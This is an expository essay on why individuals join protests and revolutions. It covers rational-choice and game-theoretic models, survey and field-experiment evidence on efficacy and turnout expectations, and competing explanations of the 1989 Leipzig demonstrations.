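In *Rebellious Collective Action Revisited* (Klosko, Muller and Opp 1987), the political theorist George Klosko objected that the model was not a rational-choice explanation. As Finkel and Muller describe the objection, one person's influence on a public good is negligible, so anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken, and a theory of rational choice cannot rest on that mistake. Muller and Opp replied by clarifying their theory and stating its assumptions.

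In a later defence, Finkel and Muller argue that people act rationally if they do what is best given their beliefs, even if they are poorly informed, and cite the economist Herbert Simon and Jon Elster. They also doubt that people's beliefs about their own influence are plainly false. People with more education, income and political skill tend to think they have more influence, and they may be right. Finkel was still defending this broader idea of rational choice two decades after Klosko's objection, with *In Defense of the 'Wide' Rational Choice Model of Collective Political Action* (2008).

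The first part of the defence succeeds. If the shopkeeper marches because she thinks she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding the outcome, her choice makes sense. But most of the explanation then rests on her estimate, and the theory of choice does not explain why she has it or why her neighbour does not.

Whether her estimate is false depends on the size of the movement. For it to be accurate, she would need to know, to within about a hundred people, how far the crowd will be from the number it needs. That is easy in a residents' campaign of fifty and practically impossible in an uprising of 800,000. The few marchers who are well-known speakers might still have a large effect by bringing others with them.

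The surveys cannot show how many people were mistaken, because the researchers never asked for a probability. In the West German survey, people rated how much they would influence politics by taking part in various activities, on a scale from 1 ("no influence") to 5 ("great influence"). A person who chose 3 might have meant that she could change the mind of a local councillor. Nobody can convert that answer into a value of *p*. The surveys therefore show that people who feel more influential protest more, but not that they think they have anything like a one in a hundred chance of changing the outcome.

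Opp seems to have come to accept that such beliefs can be wrong, at least in elections. According to Wikisum's *Opp*, an anonymous set of student notes on his 2001 article, he explained voting by a "cognitive illusion" that one's own vote can affect the result, and tested the idea on a 1998 German survey. A false belief can still cause behaviour, so Opp gives up only the claim that voters see their situation correctly.

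The political scientist Susanne Lohmann thought Opp's theory was wrong for a different reason. Game theory can explain why some self-interested people take part without assuming that anyone misjudges their influence. For example, if a petition needs 100 signatures and seems to have about 99, the next person has good reason to sign. Lohmann thought the real challenge was to explain turnouts of thousands, or even millions. A strong belief in one's own influence is also hardest to justify in those cases.

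### Does protest create the belief?

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro suggested in 1994 that believing in one's own influence might be part of an "ideology of activism", which people express because they are already activists. Finkel and Muller tested this with a panel survey from the same West German research project as the 1989 study, measuring the belief before participation in protest.

Interviewers questioned 714 adults between November 1987 and January 1988 and reached 377 of them again two years later. Both times, they asked which of 13 activities people had taken part in during the previous two years. The activities ranged from signing a petition to confronting the police and damaging property. In the second round, 44 per cent had done none of them and about 11 per cent had done five or more.

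The table gives the main results as standardised effects. The 0.11 for personal influence means that people one standard deviation above the average on that belief in 1987 later scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher on protest than otherwise similar people. An asterisk marks effects that Finkel and Muller found statistically significant.

| Belief or incentive | Its effect on protest in the next two years | Effect of earlier protest on it |
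|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 0.11* | 0.12* |
| Likely success of the group | 0.10* | 0.10* |
| Dissatisfaction with public goods | 0.10* | 0.04 |
| Necessity of unity | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Belonging to groups that encourage protest | 0.10* | 0.10* |
| Feeling good about standing up for beliefs | 0.00 | 0.11* |
| Enjoying politics | 0.03 | 0.18* |

People who believed in 1987 that they had influence went on to protest more, even after Finkel and Muller allowed for how much they had protested before. Green and Shapiro's suggestion therefore cannot fully explain the link. But earlier protest also strengthened the belief, by about as much as the belief increased later protest. Finkel and Muller describe a cycle in which protesting makes people feel more effective, which leads them to protest again. This may help explain why some people become regular activists, but not why they first protest.

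Past protest, the collective-interest beliefs and the expected costs together accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in later protest, and adding seven private incentives raised that to only 21 per cent. Of these incentives, only belonging to groups that encouraged protest had a clear effect. The satisfaction of standing up for one's beliefs, which earlier surveys had linked to protest, appeared to result from having protested. This weakens attempts to solve the paradox with a large *E*, although Finkel and Muller allow that such feelings might matter over periods shorter than two years.

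The belief in unity did not predict later protest either. This does not quite contradict the 1989 result, in which collective rationality helped explain only legal acts, because the panel study combined legal and illegal acts in a single score.

All of these effects are small. The best predictor of protest was previous protest, with an effect of 0.23. Some lasting, unmeasured trait, such as an interest in politics, could also make people both feel influential and protest. In a further test that controlled for age, education and class, Finkel and Muller still found an effect of the collective-interest beliefs, but activists differ from other people in more than these ways.

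### Confidence in the group

Psychologists have studied efficacy far more often than political scientists have, but they usually ask about the group's efficacy rather than the individual's. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 53 samples totalling 12,758 people. The average correlation between efficacy and collective action was 0.34, so efficacy accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in action. Correlations in individual samples ranged from roughly zero to 0.80.

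Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage in collective action*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people, and again found a medium-sized effect. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, reports an average correlation of 0.40 in studies that measured intentions or attitudes but only 0.24 in those that measured behaviour. Efficacy therefore accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.31 in studies that included violent action and 0.37 in the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

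In both reviews, studies that could separate cause from effect found correlations about as large as those in the other studies. This suggests that efficacy leads people to act, but of the 216 efficacy results that the later review classified by whether they could separate cause from effect, only 7 could. Researchers also know little about how to produce the belief. Anspach and Draguljic (2025) pointed out this gap in *Efficacy and Action* and designed two experiments to compare messages about what an individual, an identity group or an organisation can achieve.

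Another reason to be cautious about applying these figures to revolution is the type of disadvantage involved. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that efficacy was a weaker predictor when a group's disadvantage was built into the structure of society than when it came from a particular event or decision, such as a rise in tuition fees. Opponents of a dictatorship usually face structural disadvantage.

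Confidence in the group also differs from confidence in oneself. In these studies, researchers typically ask people whether they think that "together we can change" the problem. The answers are evidence about *s*, the chance of success in the shopkeeper's calculation, but give little information about *p*. As *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013) points out, a rational person who is sure the group will win should be more inclined to leave the work to others, yet people with more confidence in their group are more likely to take part.

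The shopkeeper's calculation suggests one way to explain this without giving up the second premise. Better odds of success lower her expected punishment and make any private reward more likely, so they can lead her to join even if she knows that joining won't change the odds. The correlations that psychologists report would look much the same under either explanation.

The 2013 article proposed measuring "participative efficacy", the belief that one's own contribution will make a difference to the collective effort, and reported that it predicted collective action in three studies. This belief is much closer to *p*, but all three studies were correlational, so they don't show whether it came before the action. Finkel and Muller's panel remains better evidence on that point because they measured confidence in oneself separately from confidence in the group, two years before they counted the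 protests. They did this in a democracy and counted signing a petition as taking part, whereas Opp's later survey in Leipzig concerned demonstrations against a government that might have opened fire.

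## Is revolt a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

A marcher may know that her presence hardly affects the outcome and still care a lot about how many others turn up. The fifth premise is that each person decides alone, and that joining does not become worthwhile because others join. That premise is false if a crowd makes marching safer or makes staying at home shameful. A movement might then need only to convince people that others will come.

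### Two games that differ in one payoff

Suppose the shopkeeper and her neighbour are each deciding whether to march for a reform. Each marcher improves the odds of reform by an amount worth 3 to both of them, and marching costs 4. These are the shopkeeper's payoffs (the neighbour's are the same with the roles reversed):

| | Neighbour marches | Neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **She marches** | 2 | −1 |
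| **She stays at home** | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one with the lamps. Her payoff is 1 higher if she stays home, whatever her neighbour does, so convincing her that he will march gives her no reason to join him. To get her to march, somebody would have to pay her more than 1 for marching or penalise her by more than 1 for staying home.

Now suppose she would be ashamed to stay at home while her neighbour marched, and that the shame is as bad as losing 2. One entry changes:

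| | Neighbour marches | Neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **She marches** | 2 | −1 |
| **She stays at home** | 1 | 0 |

In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if enough others do, and not otherwise. Suppose two neighbours each gain 1 if they both march, but one who marches alone loses 1, and staying at home is worth 0. Each will march if they think the other is more than 50 per cent likely to, and nobody has to pay or threaten them. But if each expects the other to stay at home, both will, even though both would rather have marched together.

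*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) collects several reasons from recent models, besides shame, why protesting can be more attractive when many others take part. The police are less likely to arrest any one person in a large crowd. Expressing anger may be more satisfying when many people share it, and people like to be able to say they took part in a successful revolution.

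Participation decisions are strategic complements if expecting more participants makes a person more likely to join, and strategic substitutes if it makes her less likely to join. They are complements in the assurance game, while in the prisoner's dilemma above, what a person expects her neighbour to do doesn't affect her choice. Free riding makes them substitutes when a cause needs a certain number of people and extra ones add little, because someone who expects a good turnout can conclude that she is not needed.

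### Reputation in the civil rights movement

In *Collective Action and the Civil Rights Movement* (1991), the political scientist Dennis Chong argued that activism for a public cause is often an assurance game. Campaigners against segregation in the American South lived among people they would deal with for years. Someone who left the risks to others could lose the respect of friends and fellow churchgoers, and would miss the pride of having helped. These considerations gave people little reason to protest alone or to join a campaign that was sure to fail.

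The Montgomery bus boycott fits this description well. It began on 5 December 1955 as a one-day protest against segregated seating. Black residents could see from the nearly empty buses how many others were taking part, and at a mass meeting that evening they voted to continue. The boycott lasted more than a year.

The loss of a neighbour's respect is a selective incentive that no organiser has to pay for. It becomes stronger as more people join, so it is weakest at the start. Chong's explanation therefore also requires some people who will act whether or not others follow, and the first-mover paradox applies to them.

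### One person with a different threshold

People differ in how many others they must see or expect to take part before they join in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described these numbers as thresholds in 1978. Suppose 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

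If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single participant. The first person would still break a window, but everyone else would need to see at least two rioters before joining. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would probably blame a crowd of radicals for the first riot and a lone troublemaker for the second, yet 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Observers therefore cannot infer how discontented a crowd is from how many people act. The economist Timur Kuran later used this idea to explain why the revolution in East Germany surprised almost everyone.

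The example is unusually fragile because only one person has each threshold, but large jumps can also occur in more realistic crowds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people are normally distributed around 25. About four people act if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13. The wider spread gives slightly more people low thresholds, which is just enough to draw in the rest.

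### Guessing how strong the government is

In Granovetter's model, rioters can see who has already acted, but people thinking of joining an uprising usually have to guess what others will do. Economists study this situation with models of regime change, in which nobody knows exactly how strong the government is but everyone has some private information about it, such as how nervous the local police seem.

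Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to the shopkeeper, and joining is worth *w* if her neighbour joins and *w* − 1 if he does not. *w* is higher when the government is weaker. If *w* is above 1, she should join even if she is alone, and if it is below 0, she should never join. If *w* is between 0 and 1, she should join only if he does, so she is in an assurance game. If both of them know *w* exactly, the theory does not determine whether both will join or neither will.

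This ambiguity disappears if each of them has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of *w*. If the shopkeeper's estimate is just below 1, there is roughly an even chance that her neighbour's is higher, in which case he will almost certainly join. Joining is therefore worth about 0.5 to her, so she joins. People with slightly lower estimates can then expect people like her to join, so they join too. This continues down to an estimate of 0.5, where an even chance of company makes joining worth nothing. The same reasoning, starting from people who would never join, shows that everyone with an estimate below 0.5 stays at home.

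These models therefore predict when an uprising will happen, whereas the plain assurance game allows either outcome. The prediction holds only if people's information is mostly private. If they also share accurate public information, each can guess what the others think, and both outcomes become possible again.

Ova (2026) applies this to the media in *Crisis without Collapse*, arguing that personalised news feeds make revolt less likely because people no longer all see the same thing, as they once did in a city square or on a single television channel. This conclusion is deduced from a model and depends on the payoffs. In the example above, private information leads both people to join in the upper half of the range where they might otherwise have stayed at home.

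In 2011 Shadmehr and Bernhardt published a model in which citizens are also unsure whether the next government will be any better. As a result, one citizen's participation can be either a complement to another's or a substitute for it. Suppose a revolt succeeds only if the shopkeeper and her neighbour both join, and the new government is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100 to her. Joining lowers her payoff by 5, and rebelling alone lowers it by a further 20. She knows only these odds, but her neighbour has reliable information about the new government.

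If he never joins, she loses 25 by joining. If he joins only when he has heard good news, half the time she gains 100 and half the time she rebels alone, so she expects a net gain of 35. If he joins regardless of what he has heard, the revolt always succeeds, but it brings in a bad government as often as a good one, and she expects to lose 5. She is therefore more willing to join as he becomes more willing, but only up to a point. If he is too eager, she can't learn from his joining whether the revolt is a good idea.

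### Hong Kong students and the July 1 march

Theory alone cannot settle whether people are more or less likely to join a protest when they expect a large turnout. Surveys don't help much either, because people who plan to march may assume that others will too. Cantoni and colleagues therefore changed the turnout expectations of randomly chosen students and recorded who marched.

They studied the march of 1 July 2016 in Hong Kong, part of a yearly series of protests for democracy. A week beforehand, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go, and to guess what percentage of the other participants planned to. About 17 per cent were planning to go or leaning towards it. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. In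 total, 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

Students whose earlier guess was too low raised their forecast of how many other students would actually march by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with similar students who were not given the figure. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. The table shows the number in each group who marched, calculated from the published percentages.

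| Earlier guess | Not told the figure | Told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were planning to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. So participation was a strategic substitute for these students. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that expecting one percentage point more of their fellow students to march lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 points. They warn against taking the number too literally, because the information may also have changed what students expected of the rest of Hong Kong.

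Only 37 of the students marched, so the results depend on a few people. The larger effect, among those who had guessed too high, would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence for the smaller one is much weaker. The students reported their own attendance, although a separate test suggested that they were honest about most sensitive opinions, including support for independence. They are unlikely to have been trying to please the researchers, since people doing that would probably copy what they had heard others were doing.

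Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result, and call their evidence for them suggestive. First, students may have seen a large turnout as a public good that needed them less if many others were going. More altruistic students were more likely to march, which fits this explanation. Second, students believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Third, joining a small march may be a better way to show commitment. Students who marched after lowering their expectations of turnout had friends who were more strongly opposed to the authorities than other marchers' friends were.

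That last finding counts against Shadmehr and Bernhardt's mechanism as an explanation for Hong Kong. In their model, moderates stay away when others seem too eager, so moderates should have been the ones who came when they expected a smaller crowd.

The students considered how many others would turn out, whereas the fifth premise assumes that people decide alone. But expecting a larger turnout did not make them more likely to join, so the part of the premise that the paradox needs held for them. Their behaviour does not fit the prisoner's dilemma exactly, because in that game news about turnout would not have changed their decisions. Even when participation decisions are substitutes, some people will protest, because if everyone expects nobody to turn out, some will go for that reason.

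### Rallies, climate strikes and canvassing in Europe

Experiments in Germany have produced results in both directions. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, studied rallies by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, along with the left-wing counterprotests. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 567 supporters of the AfD rallies and 897 supporters of the counterprotests, then gave each person either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout on both sides. In Berlin, the high forecast was 10,000 and the low forecast was 5,000.

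A high forecast for their own side reduced right-wing supporters' intention to go by 0.15 standard deviations and increased left-wing supporters' intention by 0.17. That means right-wing supporters became about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go, and left-wing supporters about 6 points more likely. Forecasts for the opposing side made no clear difference to either group.

Intentions are weaker evidence than attendance. The researchers asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The effect in the Berlin photographs is in the same direction as the effect on intentions, but it is only marginally significant on the left and not significant on the right.

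Hager and colleagues think that social motives outweighed free riding on the left. The counterprotests had music and a party atmosphere, whereas the AfD rallies had only speeches. Left-wing supporters also knew more people who had protested before. In a separate survey of the general population, 43 per cent said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters and 24 per cent said they would scorn them. Only 20 per cent said they would praise the AfD's marchers, and 54 per cent said they would scorn them. These differences are plausible causes, but the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

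However, people do not always become more likely to join a popular cause when they expect others to join. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the global climate strike of September 2019. As in Hong Kong, they told a randomly chosen group what share of the other respondents in their city planned to go or were leaning towards it (about a third). Each extra percentage point of expected participation lowered a person's chance of taking part by about 0.67 percentage points.

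In the raw data, people who expected more participants were slightly more likely to take part. Without randomization, the study would have suggested that people's decisions to take part were complements, even though raising their expectations made them less likely to do so. Perhaps enthusiastic people overestimated how many others shared their enthusiasm.

An experiment on election campaigning also found that activists' efforts were substitutes. For *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) worked with 1,411 supporters of a major party in a Western European country. The party had been trying to motivate people with messages that everybody was going door to door. Half of the supporters were told that 37 per cent of party members planned to canvass, which was more than most had guessed. Those who had guessed too low then planned to canvass for about three days,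 compared with four among similar supporters who had not seen the figure. The party's smartphone app also recorded them knocking on 38 per cent fewer doors, though that estimate is imprecise.

Supporters with weak ties to the party responded this way, but those with strong ties showed no consistent response. The climate and canvassing studies show that news of a good turnout can discourage people, but canvassers do not face arrest, so they do not need safety in numbers.

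### When numbers are more likely to attract people

Cantoni and colleagues think students treated other people's participation as a substitute for their own because the movement was long-running and the government still protected basic rights of speech and association. Each July 1 march could win a concession or show that the movement was still strong, so a student could reasonably leave one march to others. They do not claim that this holds for all protests. Complements, where people are more willing to join if they expect others to, may be more important in a single confrontation that will either bring down a dictator or end in the movement's defeat, as in the Arab Spring.

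Whether a larger crowd is safer for each marcher may also depend on the government. Suppose a tolerant government has a 5 per cent chance of attacking a crowd of 10,000 and a 60 per cent chance of attacking a crowd of 100,000. If an attack would injure 1 in 100 people in the smaller crowd and 1 in 200 in the larger one, a marcher's risk of injury rises from 0.05 to 0.3 per cent as the crowd grows. If the government attacked every protest, the risk would instead fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Cantoni and colleagues expect the risk to fall with crowd size where all protest is illegal, as it was in much of Eastern Europe before 1989.

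This is a reasonable argument, but none of these experiments tested it. They all took place where people could legally protest or campaign, whereas most revolutions begin where people cannot. The experiments also changed what people expected of strangers, classmates or fellow party members, but probably not what they expected of close friends, whose plans they already knew.

The number of people needed for success may matter too. In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) study what happens when people's private information becomes more alike, so that each person thinks others are more likely to have heard the same thing. They also refer to companion work on collective action, where people want to coordinate but are tempted to free ride. In that work, they find that more similar information helps people act together when success is hard to achieve and hinders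 them when it is easy.

Suppose the shopkeeper has heard that the government is weak, and her neighbour will join the revolt if he has heard the same. Success is worth 10 to her and joining costs 4. If the revolt needs both of them and there is a 50 per cent chance that he has heard the news, she expects to gain 1 by joining. If the chance rises to 80 per cent, she expects to gain 4. If the revolt needs only one of them, her joining changes the outcome only if he stays at home. She still expects to gain 1 by joining at 50 per cent, but at 80 per cent she expects to lose 2 by joining, so she stays at home.

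## The Leipzig demonstrations of 1989 as a test

Unlike the people in these experiments, East Germans in 1989 could not count on being allowed to protest. In June 1953, their government had violently suppressed a revolt by about 500,000 people (Lohmann, 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). Yet in the autumn of 1989 people in Leipzig, a city of about 530,000, marched on 13 Mondays in a row, and the government fell. Researchers have since used the marches to support very different answers to the paradox.

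### From the peace prayers to the fall of the Wall

A small congregation had met on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace at St Nicholas' Church, near Leipzig's main square. In May 1989 opposition activists found that the government had falsified local election results, and protests became more frequent. On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered at the church, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Some activists tried to march into the city centre, but the police stopped them. Many others in the crowd only wanted permission to emigrate, and Western reporters focused mostly on them. In *Die Abwanderung bestärkte den Protest*, the sociologist Detlef Pollack (2019) quotes an activist who remembered the day as very depressing.

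Hungary then opened its border with Austria, and East Germans saw television pictures of refugees celebrating their arrival in the West. On 25 September several thousand people came to the church. The police held back, some people shouted "let's go", and the crowd set off. Pollack writes that nobody seemed to be leading the march and that people at the back pushed it along. Passers-by joined as it went.

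| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September (no march) | 1,200 |
| 25 September | several thousand |
| 2 October | 8,000 to 25,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 (usual figure) |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

People who marched on 9 October had good reason to expect violence. Two days earlier, security forces had attacked demonstrators in East Berlin. The Leipzig party newspaper had printed a demand that the state stop tolerating its enemies and use armed force against them if necessary, and the authorities had brought more than 8,000 security personnel into the city. The crowd came anyway, and both sides remained peaceful. Turnout peaked in November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

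Pollack argues that the opposition groups neither called the marches nor organised them, but had kept the prayers going for years, which gave everyone else a place and a time to gather. On 24 September the Leipzig groups met the country's new civil rights organisations to coordinate their plans. They arranged to meet again on 22 October, by which time Erich Honecker, the East German leader, had resigned. Nobody paid people to march or could punish them for staying at home, so selective incentives from an organiser cannot explain the turnout.

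### A guess that became a fact

In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp (2012) traced the figure of 70,000 demonstrators on 9 October to four activists in the church office. Journalists in Berlin wanted a number. One activist said 50,000 and another said 90,000, so they settled on 70,000. One of the activists recalled that on later Mondays their media contact would tell them there had to be more people than the week before, and they would say 90,000 or so. The rising turnout that the theories try to explain is therefore partly a product of estimates by activists who knew that journalists wanted the numbers to rise.

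Opp thinks that between 124,500 and 166,000 people demonstrated on 9 October. He measured the area the crowd had occupied at 41,500 square metres and judged from photographs that three or four people had stood on each square metre. An average of two would give only 83,000. But he also had a survey in which 320 of 1,225 Leipzig residents (26 per cent) said they had marched that night. They sealed their written answers in an envelope, so they had little reason to try to impress the interviewer. The number who admitted in the survey to having belonged to the ruling party also agreed with the party's records.

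Between about a tenth and a quarter of Leipzig's residents took part on a night when the police might have opened fire. Opp notes that even 70,000 participants would be the highest rate of participation in any urban rebellion in history. Tullock's premises could still hold if only one person in a hundred had joined, but a theory of turnout this high has to explain more than a few unusual people.

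### Discontent and perceived influence

Opp's figures come from a representative survey of 1,300 residents in November and December 1990. He and his colleagues also questioned 209 members of opposition groups. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, Opp and Gern (1993) used the main survey to compare a broad set of incentives for joining the protests between May and October 1989. Political discontent, weighted by how much influence people thought they had, stood out, as the collective-interest model implies. Opp, Voss and Gern add in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that political discontent mattered, but economic discontent did not. That partly supports Tullock, who thought hardship a poor guide to revolt, but he had expected political grievances to matter just as little.

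Opp and Gern call the Leipzig demonstrations spontaneous cooperation. Thousands of people were angry about the same things, and all of them knew that something happened outside St Nicholas' at six o'clock on Mondays. This explains how a crowd could form without an organiser, but not why people came, because someone who knows where the crowd will be can still leave the marching to others.

There was plenty of free riding in Leipzig that autumn. Jochen Läßig, a leading member of the civil rights organisation New Forum, recalled that people signed up as members and attended some evening activities, but hardly anyone would take the personal risk of putting their career aside to work for it. Joining a large crowd for an evening required a much smaller sacrifice.

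Lohmann's main objection to the survey is that it took place about a year after the protests succeeded. Respondents had to say whether they had believed in 1989 that their own participation could make a difference. She doubts they would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed. Opp's checks on attendance don't answer this objection, because people can remember where they were on 9 October and still misremember what they thought their presence would achieve.

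She also disputes Opp's view that the answers show people were mistaken about their influence. In her example, a revolt succeeds if at least three of ten people join. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of joining that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If everyone with a cost below 0.28 joins, each person has a 28 per cent chance of making the difference, so joining is worthwhile for exactly those people. On average, nearly three in ten take part, and all of them judge their influence correctly.

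If everyone overestimated their influence by a tenth, the cut-off cost below which people join would rise to about 0.30. But the same game has another self-consistent outcome, with a cut-off of about 0.036. There the same overestimate lowers the cut-off to 0.032, so overconfidence does not always produce more protest.

In a reply to Lohmann, Opp insisted that the protesters had overestimated their chances, and that survey data reveal more about their attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. He has a point about the model, since we can learn little about a crowd of 100,000 from a game for ten people. But the protesters did succeed, so it is hard to show that they were too optimistic about the outcome. His claim is stronger if it means that each protester overestimated their own influence on the outcome, but the survey did not ask people to estimate that influence as a probability.

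### Opinions that people had hidden

Timur Kuran had a theory of why almost nobody foresaw the revolution. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who come to dislike their government will hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak. He called this preference falsification. If everybody does it, each person sees only other people's apparent loyalty, and the government looks much stronger than it is.

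Suppose a factory worker is ashamed of applauding at party meetings, and her shame counts as 40 on a scale that also measures punishment. If hardly anybody else speaks out, she expects a punishment of 100 for speaking out herself, so she goes on applauding. If a fifth of the factory speaks out, the expected punishment falls to 30 and she joins them, though her opinion of the government hasn't changed. Each person who stops pretending makes it safer for the next, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can set off a collapse, as in the threshold models.

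The relief of no longer having to lie is a private benefit that belongs under *E* in the shopkeeper's calculation, and people who keep pretending do not get it. Kuran therefore answers the paradox by arguing that joining can leave a person better off than staying out once the crowd is large enough. He also explains why a revolution that no one expected looks inevitable soon afterwards. When it comes, people reveal grievances they had been hiding, which gives historians plenty of evidence that the country was ready to revolt.

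Kuran published this theory before the marches began, which makes it more impressive than an explanation devised afterwards. However, nobody could have used it to forecast the marches, because it implies that such forecasts will usually fail. The surprise is also weak evidence that Kuran was right about hidden opinions. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had given up the policy of sending troops to rescue communist governments, and an observer who knew exactly what East Germans thought could still have been wrong about what Gorbachev would do.

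### Turnout as information

In Kuran's account, people know what they think of the government but not what others think. Susanne Lohmann assumes that they are also unsure how bad the government is, and that each has a little evidence about it from their own life. A demonstration brings that evidence together. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) applies this idea to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which fell into five cycles of protest. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which turnout revealed how malign the regime was until it was no longer viable.

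In Lohmann's theory, people learn from how turnout compares with what they expected. Suppose a Leipzig teacher expects 10,000 people on Monday, most of them committed dissidents and people who want to emigrate. If 25,000 come, she can infer that about 15,000 ordinary citizens have had experiences bad enough to bring them out. If she had expected 100,000 and 60,000 came, she would conclude that discontent was milder than she had thought, although the crowd was more than twice as large. The teacher also learns little from people who would protest whatever the government did. Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) describes such extremists, along with others who stay away hoping the protest will succeed without them.

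The events of September fit this account quite well. On 4 September, others could dismiss many in the crowd as activists or would-be emigrants, and no mass movement followed. On 25 September ordinary passers-by joined in, and turnout then rose to its peak on 6 November. The threat of violence on 9 October should have kept numbers down, which made a large crowd more informative. But Hungary had opened its border between 4 and 25 September, so the makeup of the crowd was not the only thing that had changed.

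Lohmann also argues that the protests slowly died out because, once everyone knew what the regime was like, people could learn little from another march. But one would expect the same decline if people march to get what they want, since the old government was gone after the free elections of March 1990, and with it the main reason to march.

### Did emigration help or hurt?

Social scientists usually expect emigration to weaken protest, because leaving is easier than fighting for change. The East German government seems to have thought so too. Around the beginning of October it let about 5,500 people leave for West Germany and allowed their close relatives to follow at once, hoping to relieve the pressure and avoid protests by the families.

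In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, the sociologist Steven Pfaff argues that the mass departure of 1989 encouraged protest by giving those who remained a focal point. Pollack agrees and points to Dresden and Plauen, where the first large crowds formed because trains carrying emigrants from Prague were passing through. The departures also made it obvious that the government no longer knew what to do.

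By contrast, *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* finds that an earlier reform, which had forced East Germany to issue more exit visas, led to a wave of emigration that reduced participation in the 1989 revolution. Applying for a visa was so hard that only the most determined people did it. Some of the most likely troublemakers therefore left, and the state could identify the rest. Seeing some people leave made others want to go, which partly offset this effect.

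The two findings are compatible. A city that has already lost its boldest residents has fewer people to start a march, but when thousands leave in a single month, those who remain may decide that the government is failing. Neither finding should be read as a general rule about emigration and revolt.

### Counties without West German television

If news of successful protests draws people out, protest should have been more common where people could see that news. East German media at first ignored the marches, but West German television reported them. Hills and distance kept its signal out of parts of the north-east and most of the Dresden district. *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) uses this gap to compare counties with and without reception.

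Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) used 2,734 protests recorded between September 1989 and March 1990, mainly in police and security service files. After allowing for more than 20 differences between counties, it found no sign that West German television made protest more likely. The result was the same when the analysis covered only each county's first protest, or only the period when other information was scarcest. Holger Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier article, as The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reported.

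The emigrants' trains ran through Dresden, in the middle of the largest area without West German television, and may have provoked protests there that hid an effect of television elsewhere. The researchers also tested subsets of counties, which reduces this problem. The study measured whether a protest took place, not how many people came, whereas Lohmann's theory is about turnout. The result counts against the popular belief that West German broadcasts spread the revolution, but people could have learned about turnout in other ways, such as by seeing the crowd in the centre of Leipzig.

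Evidence from the 1953 revolt supports the same conclusion. Observers at the time credited an American-run radio station in West Berlin with spreading the revolt. But in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found no evidence that towns with a stronger signal were more likely to protest. They think the news probably spread through social ties instead.

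### Telling the theories apart

Researchers study Leipzig because the protests there succeeded, so it is hard to know which of the city's features mattered. Many cities where no revolution followed may also have had a weekly meeting place and widespread discontent. The comparisons between counties are more informative because they include both quiet and rebellious counties, but all of them were in East Germany, whose government was about to fall.

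The turnout curve also does little to distinguish between the explanations. If everyone had ignored the size of the crowd on 9 October and noticed only that the police had not fired, they would have expected less punishment, and more people would have come the following Monday. Kuran would expect the same increase because critics had become more visible, Lohmann because the crowd had revealed something about the regime, and Opp because people felt more influential. Pollack emphasizes the indecision of the security forces, which he attributes to Honecker's cancer and the party leadership's divisions over how to respond.

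Evidence about private opinion would distinguish Kuran's explanation from Lohmann's. If Kuran is right and people had merely been hiding their views, a truly confidential survey should have found widespread hostility before September and little change during the autumn. If Lohmann is right and they were learning about the regime from the marches, their private opinion of it should have worsened from week to week. East German officials carried out secret surveys, and Kern and Hainmueller (2009) later used some of them in *Opium for the Masses* to argue that Western television had helped to stabilise the regime. But people who hid their views of the government from colleagues may well have hidden them from its interviewers too.

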